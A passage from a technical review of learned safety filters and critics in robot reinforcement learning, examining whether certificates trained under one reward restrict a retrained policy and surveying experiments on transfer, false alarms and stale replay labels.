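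In the vision-based task, a simulated agent had to reach a goal and avoid a circular obstacle, using overhead images. The dataset held 3,000 runs, some safe and some unsafe. One controller steered towards the goal by a fixed formula. Two others were clones, networks trained to imitate the recorded actions. One clone was trained on all the runs and the other on only the safe ones.

Tabbara and Sibai compared a plain barrier function with a conservative one. For each safe recorded state, the conservative version samples random actions, predicts the states they lead to, and lowers the function's value there. This is meant to keep the system away from unfamiliar states, where the certificate is unreliable. The table gives results over 50 runs for each pair.

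| Controller | Plain: reached goal | Plain: collided | Conservative: reached goal | Conservative: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 34% | 20% | 58% | 4% |
| Clone of all runs | 68% | 6% | 86% | 0% |
| Clone of safe runs | 78% | 16% | 94% | 0% |

The same conservative barrier function gave a 94% success rate with one controller and 58% with another. Tabbara and Sibai explain that a learned barrier function usually violates its own condition for some states and actions, and that the controller determines which of these the filter has to evaluate. The clones propose actions like those in the data, where the function is more likely to be accurate. In a simpler version of the task, where the agent was given its position and needed no images, the choice of controller hardly mattered. Both barrier functions prevented every collision with all three controllers, and success rates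 stayed between 91% and 95%.

Safety also depended on the controller in a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, where a normalised cost below 1 counts as safe. With the conservative barrier function as the filter, the cost was 0.03 for the controller cloned from safe runs but 1.40 for a controller from another offline learning method. Without a filter, the second controller's cost was 2.82, so the filter reduced the cost but did not make the controller safe.

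Conservatism improved both safety and success in the vision task, so a preference for familiar states does not always hurt performance. But all the controllers had the same goal as the recorded runs. If a new reward favoured a safe route that no recorded run had taken, the conservative penalty would lower the value of states along it, and the filter might turn the agent back.

Treating unfamiliar states as failures worked much worse. In the swimming task, the average cost over five controllers was 1.49 without a filter and 0.59 with the conservative barrier function. An earlier method, which labels a state unsafe if only an unlikely action leads to it, raised the average to 5.1. When Tabbara and Sibai labelled every state reached by a random action as unsafe, the average rose to between 6.6 and 6.9. Nearby states then had conflicting labels, which made a reliable boundary hard to learn. Extreme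 pessimism about new behaviour can therefore make a controller less safe as well as more restricted.

### False alarms when conditions change

Ju and colleagues show what false alarms look like during a run, though they changed the terrain instead of the reward. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. They used two kinds of critic. The state-only critic rates a state, so the filter first uses a nominal physics model to predict where an action will lead. The state-action critic rates the action directly and learns the effects of actions from recorded steps.

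In one run on uneven ground, where the nominal model did not match the new conditions, the state-only version predicted that safety would soon drop to about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is safe. The value for the state the robot reached stayed close to 1, but the filter had already changed the robot's actions. Over five random seeds, the state-action version performed better with pushes and uneven ground, while the state-only version performed better with frequent random noise in the actions.

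This ranking might not carry over to a reward change. If the dynamics stay the same, a good physics model stays accurate and can predict the effects of actions that the old policy never tried, whereas the state-action critic has to extrapolate for those actions. The old policy still has some influence on the model-based approach, because the value of the predicted state comes from labels that the old policy helped to produce.

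Ju and colleagues also compared their state-action critic with the fall predictor from SafeFall, an earlier method for protecting humanoid robots. SafeFall's predictor learns to mark roughly the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe, while their critic learns from whole windows of future steps.

| Test with pushes | Critic of Ju and colleagues | SafeFall predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 16.8% |
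| Flat: safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Flat: steps of warning before a failure | 30 | 12 |
| Uneven: unsafe episodes rated safe | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Uneven: safe episodes rated unsafe | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Uneven: steps of warning before a failure | 25 | 17 |

The earlier warning came with more than four times as many false alarms. Ju and colleagues accept this because a missed failure is worse, and a filter based on their critic also did better under pushes than one based on the SafeFall predictor. In their tests, a window of 25 steps (half a second) worked best, while 50 steps tended to make the filter too restrictive in unfamiliar conditions. A long window should cause more trouble after a change of policy, since more of the old policy's later actions affect each label.

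Their data storage could also make the critic keep flagging states that a new policy handles safely. They keep unsafe records in a separate buffer so that the critic does not forget rare failures as the policy improves, and they draw 80% of each training batch from it. This raises the predicted risk everywhere. If only 5% of all records were unsafe, a standard classifier trained on such batches would estimate a true risk of 2% as about 61%, so engineers can't read its output as a probability. Old failures also stay in the training data after a new policy has learned to avoid them. Replacing them with new failures would not solve the problem, because a policy that handles a state well produces few failures there.

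### Labels from a recovery policy

One solution is to keep the old states but replace their labels. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained two policies for a four-legged robot. The compliant policy follows speed commands and yields to pushes, while the recovery policy is trained only to regain balance. The critic determines when the recovery policy should take over.

The researchers first ran the compliant policy in simulation under random pushes. Whenever the robot failed, they stored the states from the 150 preceding time steps. They then restarted the simulator from each of those states with the recovery policy in control and recorded whether it saved the robot. The critic learned to predict from the state whether the recovery policy would succeed. It therefore rates a state as safe if the recovery policy can save the robot from there, even if the compliant policy failed.

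In the warehouse example, restarting the 1,000 old fast approaches under the new policy would replace the 30% failure rate with about 2%, without the need to collect 2,500 new approaches to dilute the old ones. The method needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, which a real robot can't do.

Zhang and colleagues tested the controller against pushes of different strengths and compared the critic with a simple rule that switched to the recovery policy when the robot's body rotated too fast. For pushes between 300 and 600 newtons, the robot stayed up in 90.8% of cases with the critic and 68.4% with the rule. For weaker pushes, it stayed up more than 99% of the time with either one. Below 200 newtons, changing the critic's threshold had hardly any effect, which suggests that the critic rarely gave false alarms.

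These results support the complete design, but they don't isolate the benefit of the new labels, because no version used a critic trained on the compliant policy's outcomes alone. The states still came from the compliant policy's failures, so if a new reward led the robot into other dangerous states, the critic would have no labels there until someone collected them.

### Records from both the task and backup policies

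*FAITH* avoids outcome labels and keeps a large buffer of old steps, including unsafe ones and ones close to the edge of the safe set. With $g$ positive in failure states, as before, its critic trains towards

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\max\big\{g(s),\,Q(s',\mu(s'))\big\}$$

where $\mu$ is the backup policy. An old crash does much less harm here than in a critic trained on outcomes. Suppose the old policy entered a fast approach, braked late and crashed. The record of the approach shows only which state came next, and the target then asks how well the backup policy could do from that state. The late braking is a separate record with its own value. As long as the backup policy is good and the critic is accurate for its actions, the old policy's clumsiness doesn't spread backwards to the approach.

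The second condition also requires data from the backup policy, so the backup policy controls some of the runs during FAITH's training. Without these runs, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 97.7% in a simulated car task, and from 100% to an average of 83.9% over three seeds in a task with a point mass between two limits. The reported spread in the point-mass task is consistent with two seeds at 100% and one at about 52%, so the whole drop may have come from a single seed.

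Removing the backup runs left mostly the task policy's actions, the reverse of the problem with the bag, where the buffer held the safety policy's actions and lacked the task's. A filter needs records of both because it has to rate the proposed action and estimate what a good safety policy could do next.

The paper also reports a test in which a finished filter was frozen and a new task policy was trained through it. In the point-mass task, 99.98% of episodes were safe, with almost the same return as before. In the car task, all episodes were safe, and the average return was 18.5 instead of 19.2. The filter therefore did not depend on the particular task policy trained alongside it. But the reward was the same, so the new policy probably visited much the same states, and the test provides little evidence about the filter's safety on routes that only a different reward would favour.

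For a humanoid robot, the training also penalises the backup policy for straying from recorded actions, to reduce extrapolation. The penalty makes the critic's targets more reliable, but it brings back some dependence on the old data. If those data contain no good way to recover, the backup policy is less likely to find one.

### Pessimism where the critic is uncertain

Bethell and colleagues keep the conservative critic's main idea but apply the pessimism selectively. Their training loss raises the predicted cost of random actions relative to recorded ones, with a different weight for each record:

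$$\tilde u(s,a)=\log\big(1+u(s,a)\big)\times\begin{cases}2&\text{if the predicted cost is above the batch average}\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The uncertainty $u$ measures how much a record could still change the critic's parameters. Where the critic has learned all it can from similar records, $u$ is small and the extra pessimism is almost zero.

After each update, they also move the predicted costs of the most uncertain records towards those of similar records with more certain predictions. Without this step, the average cost in one driving task rose from 6.32 to 8.02. After a reward change, the step could bias the critic towards the old policy, because most of the records with more certain predictions would come from that policy.

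A test in a simulated driving task compared the critic's predictions around hazards with the true costs to see whether selective pessimism distorts the critic less. The policy uses the critic's gradient to determine which way to change its action. The error in this gradient was 0.10 for the selectively pessimistic critic, 0.58 for a standard critic and 1.95 for a uniformly conservative one. The conservative critic separated safe from unsafe areas slightly better, but its gradient was a poor guide to moving between them.

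The effect on driving was smaller. In the task with the cost of 6.32, the selective critic earned a reward of 7.69. The conservative critic earned 6.45 at a cost of 6.49. In a related task, the selective critic again earned more (6.38 against 5.48), but its cost was also higher (6.01 against 5.57). None of the tests changed the reward after training.

With this method, the critic would still assign high costs to a new policy's unfamiliar actions at first. But Bethell and colleagues use the critic to set a penalty during training, not to block actions, so the policy can still try an action whose cost the critic overestimates, and the recorded outcome can correct the estimate. A filter that applied a fixed threshold to the same critic could keep blocking that action indefinitely.

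## Experiments that kept the certificate and changed the task

The most direct way to measure lock-in would be to change only the reward of a trained system, then train the new policy twice, once with the old certificate and once with a retrained one. No published study appears to have done this, but several have reused a certificate, or something with the same function, on a different task. The earliest, by Srinivasan and colleagues, is still among the closest to changing only the reward.

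### A critic trained on one task and frozen for the next

Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), has two phases. During pre-training, the agent learns an easy task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and a safety critic learns alongside it. The critic screens the policy's actions with a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\bar\pi(a|s)\propto\begin{cases}\pi(a|s)&\text{if } Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

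The critic trains on runs of this screened policy $\bar\pi$, so that its estimates describe the risk of an action followed by cautious behaviour. The agent also picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, which provides more data near the safety boundary. However, the next action in the training target comes from the unscreened policy, because early in training the critic rejects almost every action. Its estimates therefore describe a somewhat riskier policy than the one that runs.

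In the second phase, the critic stays fixed. The policy starts from its old weights and learns the new task while the critic screens its actions and a penalty discourages it from proposing risky ones. If none of the sampled actions passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that such actions usually steady the robot but limit the reward it can earn in the rest of the episode. A false alarm can therefore reduce the new policy's reward well beyond the step where it occurs.

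The default settings limit how far ahead the critic can detect failure. With a discount factor of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.12, which is above the threshold of 0.1, but at seven steps the value is 0.08 and the action passes. As with a short prediction window, this should make the critic easier to reuse, but the critic can't detect a crash in time to prevent it if the crash becomes unavoidable more than six steps before it happens.

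Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy that arises while learning the new task keeps its discounted probability of failure within the threshold. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action in its training data.
- Those data cover every state and action that the agent meets in the new task.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
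- Any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

The last two assumptions explain why the proof works for a new policy. Under them, the screen removes every action that could fail at the next step and always leaves an alternative, whichever policy is in control. But the last assumption does not hold for some real dangers. With a threshold of 10%, for example, squeezing past a forklift at a 5% risk of collision violates it.

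A new reward is most likely to violate the second assumption, full coverage. Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions only for the proof and leave the critic's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to future work.

### Faster walking, safer navigation and a cautious hand

The walking experiment changed only the reward. A simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. With the frozen critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the new speed. An agent trained with the same basic algorithm but no critic fell roughly three times as often. The critic also made learning faster and steadier, since falls end episodes early. A separate variant kept the target speed but increased the friction of the feet by 25%, which changed the dynamics.

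The agent without a critic had also pre-trained without one, so part of the difference may come from a less cautious starting policy. The increase of 0.1 m/s is also small, so the robot probably stayed close to states the critic had been trained on. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the critic would perform under a reward that requires a different way of moving.

In the navigation task, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. All the methods learned good policies, but only the agent with the critic was safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1%. This result is harder to interpret as transfer because the paper does not describe how the task differed between the two phases.

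The third task is the most relevant to lock-in because only the goal changed. A simulated five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube by 90 degrees and then had to turn it by 135. The agent with the frozen critic dropped the cube less often than any other agent, but the agent without a critic became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the frozen-critic agent's policy as overly cautious.

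That could be lock-in, or the larger turn may be risky and the critic correct to block it. The agent without a critic performed better but dropped the cube more often, so its performance doesn't show that a safe policy could have done as well. The study did not include a critic retrained on the larger turn, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

An appendix experiment suggests that the critic's training data do matter. On the faster walking task, the researchers compared critics trained with and without a small buffer of recent runs. The critic trained with recent runs led to a significantly higher reward, which they attribute to its being less pessimistic. The description is brief, but the caption places this extra training in the first phase, so the experiment seems to compare two frozen critics rather than a frozen critic with a retrained one.

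The threshold can also carry over caution from the old task. In the navigation task with stronger noise, the agent went around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and between them when it was 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues advise setting the threshold during pre-training, because experimenting with it on the real task would be unsafe. An engineer who follows this advice keeps a threshold chosen for the old task, even if a new reward would justify a different one.

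### Carrying over a safe policy

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, transfer a policy instead of a critic. Their method, SaGui, first trains a "guide" policy without the later task's reward. The guide learns to stay within a constraint-cost budget while moving around as much as possible. A new policy, the "student", then learns the later task while the guide stays fixed.

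Two mechanisms connect them. The student's reward includes a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to choose:

$$r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a|s)$$

The weight $\beta$ on the pull towards the old policy rises while the student exceeds its cost budget and falls once the student is within it, whereas a fixed filter keeps the same limits indefinitely. In the second mechanism, the student acts from the start of each run until the first unsafe event, and the guide then takes over until the run ends. This can't prevent the first unsafe event, so it suits a budget that allows a few such events but not a rule that forbids all collisions.

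Yang, Simão and colleagues prove that the guide still meets the budget in the new task, whatever the reward, if the actions and the safety-related dynamics are the same and the new budget is at least as large. The student may observe things that the guide can't, such as the position of a goal.

The tests used three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with ten random seeds each. The guide trained without goals and was rewarded only for distance covered. Only two methods stayed within the budget throughout training on the new task. One was SaGui with the handover rule, and the other relied on an expert that could already do that task.

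Two further agents carried over their own networks after pre-training on the guide's reward. They gained no safety benefit compared with learning from scratch, and the pre-training may even have harmed them. If their safety critics moved over with the rest, which seems likely, this comes fairly close to comparing an inherited critic with a new one under a change of reward. But these critics continued to learn, and they did not act as filters. The policy and its reward estimates also carried over, and Yang, Simão and colleagues suspect the reward estimates in particular. (Networks can preserve old behaviour without any certificate.)

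Variants of SaGui show how a safe policy can limit what a new one learns. When only the guide collected data, training was safe but the student never found the best safe policy. When only the student collected data, it eventually learned a safe policy but exceeded the budget early in training. Keeping the bonus's weight fixed or reducing it on a set schedule slowed the student's progress without changing its safety. The adaptive weight seems better suited to a change of reward, since it responds to what the student does.

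*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for driving. A teacher learns basic driving in a simpler environment, without the target reward, and then guides a student. The student is rewarded for efficiency and reaching a goal, and penalized for collisions. Because the environment changed along with the reward, and the reward included part of the safety requirement, the experiment can't isolate the effect of a new task reward alone.

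### A new reward changes the price of safety

In the warehouse example, an old policy's expected number of bumps does not depend on the reward. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, build a transfer method on this fact. They describe each step by a vector of features $\phi$, such as shelves scanned or bumps suffered, and write both the reward and the constraint cost as weighted sums of them, with weights $w_r$ and $w_c$. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of $\phi$ after action $a$, if policy $\pi$ then takes over. This gives

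$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w_r,\qquad Q_c^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w_c$$

A new reward changes only $w_r$. The safety estimate of every old policy stays valid, and its reward estimate needs only a new multiplication. The robot then picks the action with the best combined value over all the old policies $\pi_i$:

$$\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\big\{Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a)\big\}$$

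The paper scores safe steps instead of penalizing unsafe ones, which is equivalent. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of constraint cost, and it does not carry over when the reward changes.

In the earlier example of the narrow gap (1 point for 4 bumps) and the crowded aisle (10 points for 2), the best policy used the gap half the time, which corresponds to a penalty of a quarter of a point per bump. If both rewards become ten times larger, the best policy stays the same, but the right penalty is now 2.5 points. With the old penalty, the robot always uses both the gap and the aisle and averages 7 bumps, including 1 that it can't avoid, against a budget of 5. If the rewards become a hundred times smaller, the old penalty keeps the robot out of the aisle even though the budget allows it. Both problems occur even though the predicted number of bumps is correct.

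Feng and colleagues estimate the constraint's penalty weight for the new task without training on that task. They find the old policy that does best under the current weight, raise the weight if that policy breaks the constraint, lower it if the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and repeat. They prove that this converges if the step sizes shrink suitably and some mixture of old policies meets the constraint.

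Like a critic for an old policy, the method still depends on what the old policies would do, so it undervalues a route that none of them would complete. Its error bound grows with the distance between the new reward weights and those of the most similar old task, multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 for $\gamma=0.99$. The bound also includes the error in the weight on the safety penalty.

All three tests were simulations in which only the rewards changed between tasks, while the dynamics stayed the same. They used a grid of four rooms with traps, a two-joint arm, and a robot that moved between buttons. The method generally had the fewest failures, and it earned more reward as tasks accumulated. Two methods that learned without transfer did not converge and performed poorly.

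This experiment compares reuse with retraining when only the reward changes. However, retraining replaced the policy, the reward estimates and the safety estimates together, so the benefit of keeping the safety estimates alone is unknown. In the four-room test, fixing the penalty weight at 0 or 1 led to more failures than re-estimating it. Updating it less often also led to more failures.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) use a related separation in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* for the opposite problem, where the constraint cost changes, for example because obstacles have moved. When it changes, they update a single weight matrix instead of retraining the whole network.

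### A certified region around the old policy's weights

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) attaches the certificate to the policy network's weights. The engineer first supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could cause a failure at the next step. The method then looks for the largest box around the old weights in which every policy is safe. After each training step on the new task, it moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

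The method certifies the box only if the safe actions have a total probability above $M/(1+M)$ in every state where a mistake is possible, where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any such state. If three of the four actions are safe, for example, their total must be above 75%. The most likely safe action then has a probability above 25% and the unsafe one has less, so a controller that always takes the most likely action chooses safely. To check this for every policy in the box at once, the method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers.

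The guarantee holds for any reward and needs no filter while the system runs. But it covers safety only in the old task, and Anisimov and colleagues say that the box of permitted weights may not contain a policy that reaches the new goal. The method ties the new policy to the old one more directly than a filter does, because it limits how far the weights can move from their old values. It excludes networks that behave exactly like a permitted one but have their internal units in a different order. The range calculation also becomes less precise in deeper networks, which makes the box smaller.

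The experiments used two small grid worlds with ten seeds each. In Frozen Lake the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect good apples and avoid bad ones. The researchers compared their method with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task without setting a hard limit on those changes.

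| Result after retraining | Unrestricted | Weight penalty | Certified box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: safe runs on the old task | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: reward on the new task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: critical states handled safely on the old task | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: reward on the new task | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

In these examples, the box contained a good new policy. On larger versions of Frozen Lake, safety on the old task stayed perfect, but performance on the new task fell slightly at the largest size, 8 by 8.

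The holes and apples were in different places in the new tasks, so the dangerous states changed too, and safety on the old layout did not imply safety on the new one. If only the reward had changed, the method's guarantee would also have covered the new task. The method would still have had to enumerate every state where a mistake is possible, which limits it to small or coarsely discretized problems.

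### Starting from a policy that ignored safety

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use "transfer" in a different sense in *CRAX*, a fast simulation benchmark. They trained a policy that ignored constraint costs for half of the training budget, then used its weights to start a safe learning method for the other half. There was no old certificate to keep. The reward and dynamics stayed the same, but the constraint counted only in the second half.

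The results differed by task. In a reaching task with a two-joint arm, all but one of the safe learning methods exceeded the cost limit after the transfer, so the old policies' unsafe behavior evidently carried over. Transfer helped on a walking path with hazards, where policies trained from scratch were too cautious and left much of the cost budget unused. The transferred policies made better use of it. Transfer did not help in the other two tasks.

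A second approach trained agents on progressively harder levels, with more hazards or stricter limits, and carried the weights from each level to the next. This helped in three of the four tasks, though not with every method. Inherited networks may therefore adapt better to gradual change than to a sudden new constraint, but neither approach introduced a new reward.

CRAX also measured how results vary with the number of seeds, which helps in judging the other studies. Averaged over its tasks, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three seeds happened to agree and gave a narrower interval than 20 seeds did. With only three runs of each, researchers could easily miss a small difference between a kept and a retrained certificate, or find one that isn't real. Computing time doesn't prevent them from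 running more seeds, since a run of 500 million steps with the basic algorithm took 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

| Experiment | Reward | Dynamics or layout | Old policy's weights | Retrained certificate for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues: walking speed, cube | Changed | Same | Carried over | None |
| Srinivasan and colleagues: foot friction | Same | Changed | Carried over | None |
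| Yang, Simão and colleagues | Changed | Same for safety | Guide kept, student new | None in isolation |
| Feng and colleagues | Changed | Same | Old value estimates reused | Only as part of full retraining |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Changed in Poisoned Apple | Changed | Carried over, within the box | None |
| Tomilin and colleagues: transfer | Same | Same, constraint added | Carried over | No certificate to keep |

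### Filters meant for more than one task

Some recent designs avoid dependence on an old task policy by learning safety first. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a safety critic and a fallback policy before any task policy. The filter built from them stays in place during task training and deployment. If it finds no acceptable action near the proposed one, it uses the fallback. Because the filter is active during training, the task policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. A policy for a second reward could learn in the same way.

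The choice of safety policy still affects later task reward. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares three sources of risk estimates during the same later task training. Reward was highest with a critic for an exploratory policy, lower with a measure based on the minimum distance to obstacles, and lowest with a critic for the recovery policy, even though the critic of a skilled recovery policy should in principle be the most permissive. Of the two critics, only the exploratory one gave estimates that fell evenly with distance from the obstacle, probably because an exploratory policy approaches obstacles from many directions. All three cases used the same task reward, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the risk estimate but doesn't test a second task.

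One filter can evidently serve several tasks. *CrossSafe* (2026) covers five tasks and five robot bodies, and trained its filter five times, leaving out a different body each time. On the left-out bodies, the filter cut the collision rate by an average of 14.3 percentage points while changing only 9.2% of the actions, and it improved 19 of the 25 combinations of task and body. On a seven-jointed Franka arm, after training only on six-jointed arms, collisions fell from 66.0% to 60.4% and task success rose from 40.4% to 45.2%. These tests left out bodies rather than tasks. They show that a learned filter can still reduce collisions after a considerable change in the robot, which is in some ways harder than a new reward, but they don't show how it treats behaviour that only a new reward would favour.

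Other designs let the critic continue to learn. *Recovery RL* (2020) pre-trains a risk critic on stored data, then updates it on runs in which the task and recovery policies share control, so the critic can adapt to a new task policy. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, also update their critic during operation, but they freeze the task policy. With the updated critic, the number of collision-free attempts in a simulated pick-and-place task rose from 9 to 130 out of 150, but the policy's objective never changed.

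*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses the opposite order for a robot hand, training the task policy first and then fitting a filter to it. This avoids retraining the policy to make it safer, which takes 28 to 30 hours for most objects and 42 for a wineglass. That time would not be saved after a reward change, because the policy would need retraining anyway.

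### Evidence from real robots

*SEVI* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of safety critics in its hardware tests, which include a task where a robot inserts a USB plug. The tests used the same task-learning algorithm and recovery policy for every recovery-based method, so differences in those methods' results come from the critic and the rule for intervening. For the USB task, the recovery policy had learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from near-failures. Nearly the same design could compare a critic kept after a reward change with a retrained one, but each task had only one reward.

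*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) improves a pre-trained policy on real robot arms, using a learned safety check. A model predicts whether the policy's next few steps would break the safety limit, and if so, a recovery policy takes over. The task policy changes as it trains, so the check has to judge behaviour that differs from the initial policy's. But the policy's estimates of future reward also carry over from pre-training, which suggests that the reward stayed the same and that the policy was refining the old task rather than switching to a new one.

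Wendl and colleagues tested their race car under new dynamics, not a new reward. They also tested their method in simulation on five tasks with changed dynamics, and it stayed within the cost budget throughout learning in all five. It also did so with camera images as input. The drones described earlier, which kept clear of a walking robot, flew with a learned barrier function, but no policy was retrained for a second reward.

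These trials show that learned safety checks can work with real sensors and motors, but they are too small to establish that failures are rare. A robot that fails in 1% of runs will complete 60 runs without a failure more than half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. There appears to be no published field record of a robot whose operators changed its reward and kept its learned certificate.

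Lock-in is even harder to measure on hardware than failure, because nobody knows how well the best safe policy would perform, and removing the filter to find out would put the robot at risk. The practical benchmark is a second policy trained behind a newly fitted certificate, but none of these hardware studies trained such a policy for a new reward.

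## Other reasons old behaviour survives a reward change

Suppose engineers give the warehouse robot a reward for scanning stock, retrain it behind the old safety filter, and find that it still takes the empty aisle. Lock-in would explain this, but so would several retraining faults unrelated to the certificate.

Engineers can use the filter's log to narrow down the cause. If the policy keeps proposing the crowded aisle and the filter keeps replacing that action, the certificate is at least part of the cause. If the policy never proposes it, the cause may lie elsewhere, although a policy trained behind a filter may also stop proposing actions that the filter always blocks. To find out which, engineers can retrain the policy in a simulator with the filter switched off. If the robot still takes the empty aisle, something other than the certificate is the cause.

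### A new reward that still favours the old behaviour

The old behaviour may be the best under the new reward. In the earlier example both aisles take equally long, so switching aisles would not raise the robot's score under a new reward for speed. Engineers can check this by scoring runs of the old and the desired behaviour under the new reward.

Hand-written rewards can favour behaviour that nobody wanted. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of short video clips, describes a simulated walker that achieved the maximum score on the benchmark's own reward while walking on one leg. When trained with a reward learned from 200 human choices, it walked on both. High reward with unwanted behaviour distinguishes this cause from the others, which usually leave the reward below what the robot could achieve.

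### Stored steps that carry the old reward

The old rewards in a replay buffer do not affect the safety critic, but the task critic, the network that estimates future reward, learns from them. If a share $f$ of the records for some event still carry the old reward, the network learns roughly

$$\hat r = f\,r_{\text{old}}+(1-f)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the dynamics unchanged. An agent could go to either of two targets, worth 4 and 2 points. After the agent learned to prefer the first target, that target's value dropped to 1. The agent then trained only while confined to a zone around that target, so it had to combine the new reward there with what it already knew about the rest of the environment.

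In a simulated reaching task, DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world and plans with it, still predicted about 2.5 points for the first target at the end of training. That is halfway between the old and new rewards, and more than the 2 points available at the other target. By the formula above, the first target's predicted reward stays higher as long as more than a third of its records are old. The experiment involved no certificate, so stale labels alone can evidently keep an agent pursuing its old goal.

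A smaller buffer discarded the old records sooner, which corrected the prediction for the first target. But it also discarded records from everywhere else, so the model stopped predicting the second target's reward correctly. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved both problems by deleting only the oldest records near each new one. The agents then came close to the best possible performance in every environment tested.

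Some replay methods probably make the problem of stale labels worse. Prioritised replay repeats the steps on which the critic's prediction error is largest. Once the critic has adapted to a change, its predictions no longer match the outdated records, so the method replays those records more often. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this by changing friction and joint damping halfway through training. On a simulated running robot, prioritised replay earned about 11,800 points without a change and 5,200 after the largest one. Their own method, which favours old records that the change has affected least, earned 9,900. They did not change the reward, but the same argument applies to old reward labels.

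Engineers can easily diagnose stale labels if they can compute the new reward from the stored states and actions. They recalculate every stored reward and train again, and if the old behaviour disappears, the labels were the cause. *PEBBLE* recalculates all the rewards in its buffer each time its learned reward changes, which significantly improved learning on a four-legged walking task. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does the same for traffic signals.

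### Value networks that start from old weights

Old behaviour can survive even when every stored reward is labelled correctly, because the task critic also learns from its own earlier estimates. Suppose an old route earned 1 point per step and now earns nothing, while a new route is worth 50 points in total and the network already estimates this accurately. With a discount factor of 0.99, the network's initial estimate for the old route is 100. The first round of updates sets this to $0+0.99\times100=99$, and after $k$ rounds it is $100\times0.99^k$. The old route therefore keeps the higher estimate for 68 rounds.

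An inherited task critic delays the change in behaviour, so the old behaviour should fade as training continues, and fade faster if engineers restart the critic and keep everything else. Yang, Simão and colleagues suspected this cause in their pre-trained agents.

The disadvantage can last longer than this arithmetic suggests. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared a critic pre-trained on 64 robot tasks with a randomly initialised one on new scenes and objects. The pre-trained critic began with a much higher success rate, lost its lead after one iteration and then fell behind. The experiment used three random seeds, and it is only indirect evidence about a new reward because it changed the scenes or objects instead.

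The best old policy may also be a poor starting point for learning the next task. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) stored a few hundred competent policy variants for each of several grid-world tasks. The variant that performed best on an old task was often not the one that adapted best to the next.

Starting the critic from random weights is also risky. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concerns policies that learn corrections to a good existing controller. An untrained critic's value estimates are inaccurate at first, and training such a policy on them can ruin the controller's good performance. Training the critic on some of the existing controller's runs prevents this, but makes the critic accurate mainly near the old behaviour.

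*HuMBLE* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots, keeps an old critic but refits it for 5,000 iterations before the policy starts to change, because the critic had learned the values of a different policy.

### Too little exploration

A policy trained for a long time on one reward usually becomes very predictable. If the warehouse robot now takes the crowded aisle once in a thousand runs on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't take that aisle at all in the next thousand. Until it takes the aisle, it can't discover that the new reward favours it.

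Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and low entropy means it nearly always picks the same action. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes rewarded actions more likely, leaving fewer chances to try others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the entropy of a language-model search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as the agent stopped exploring.

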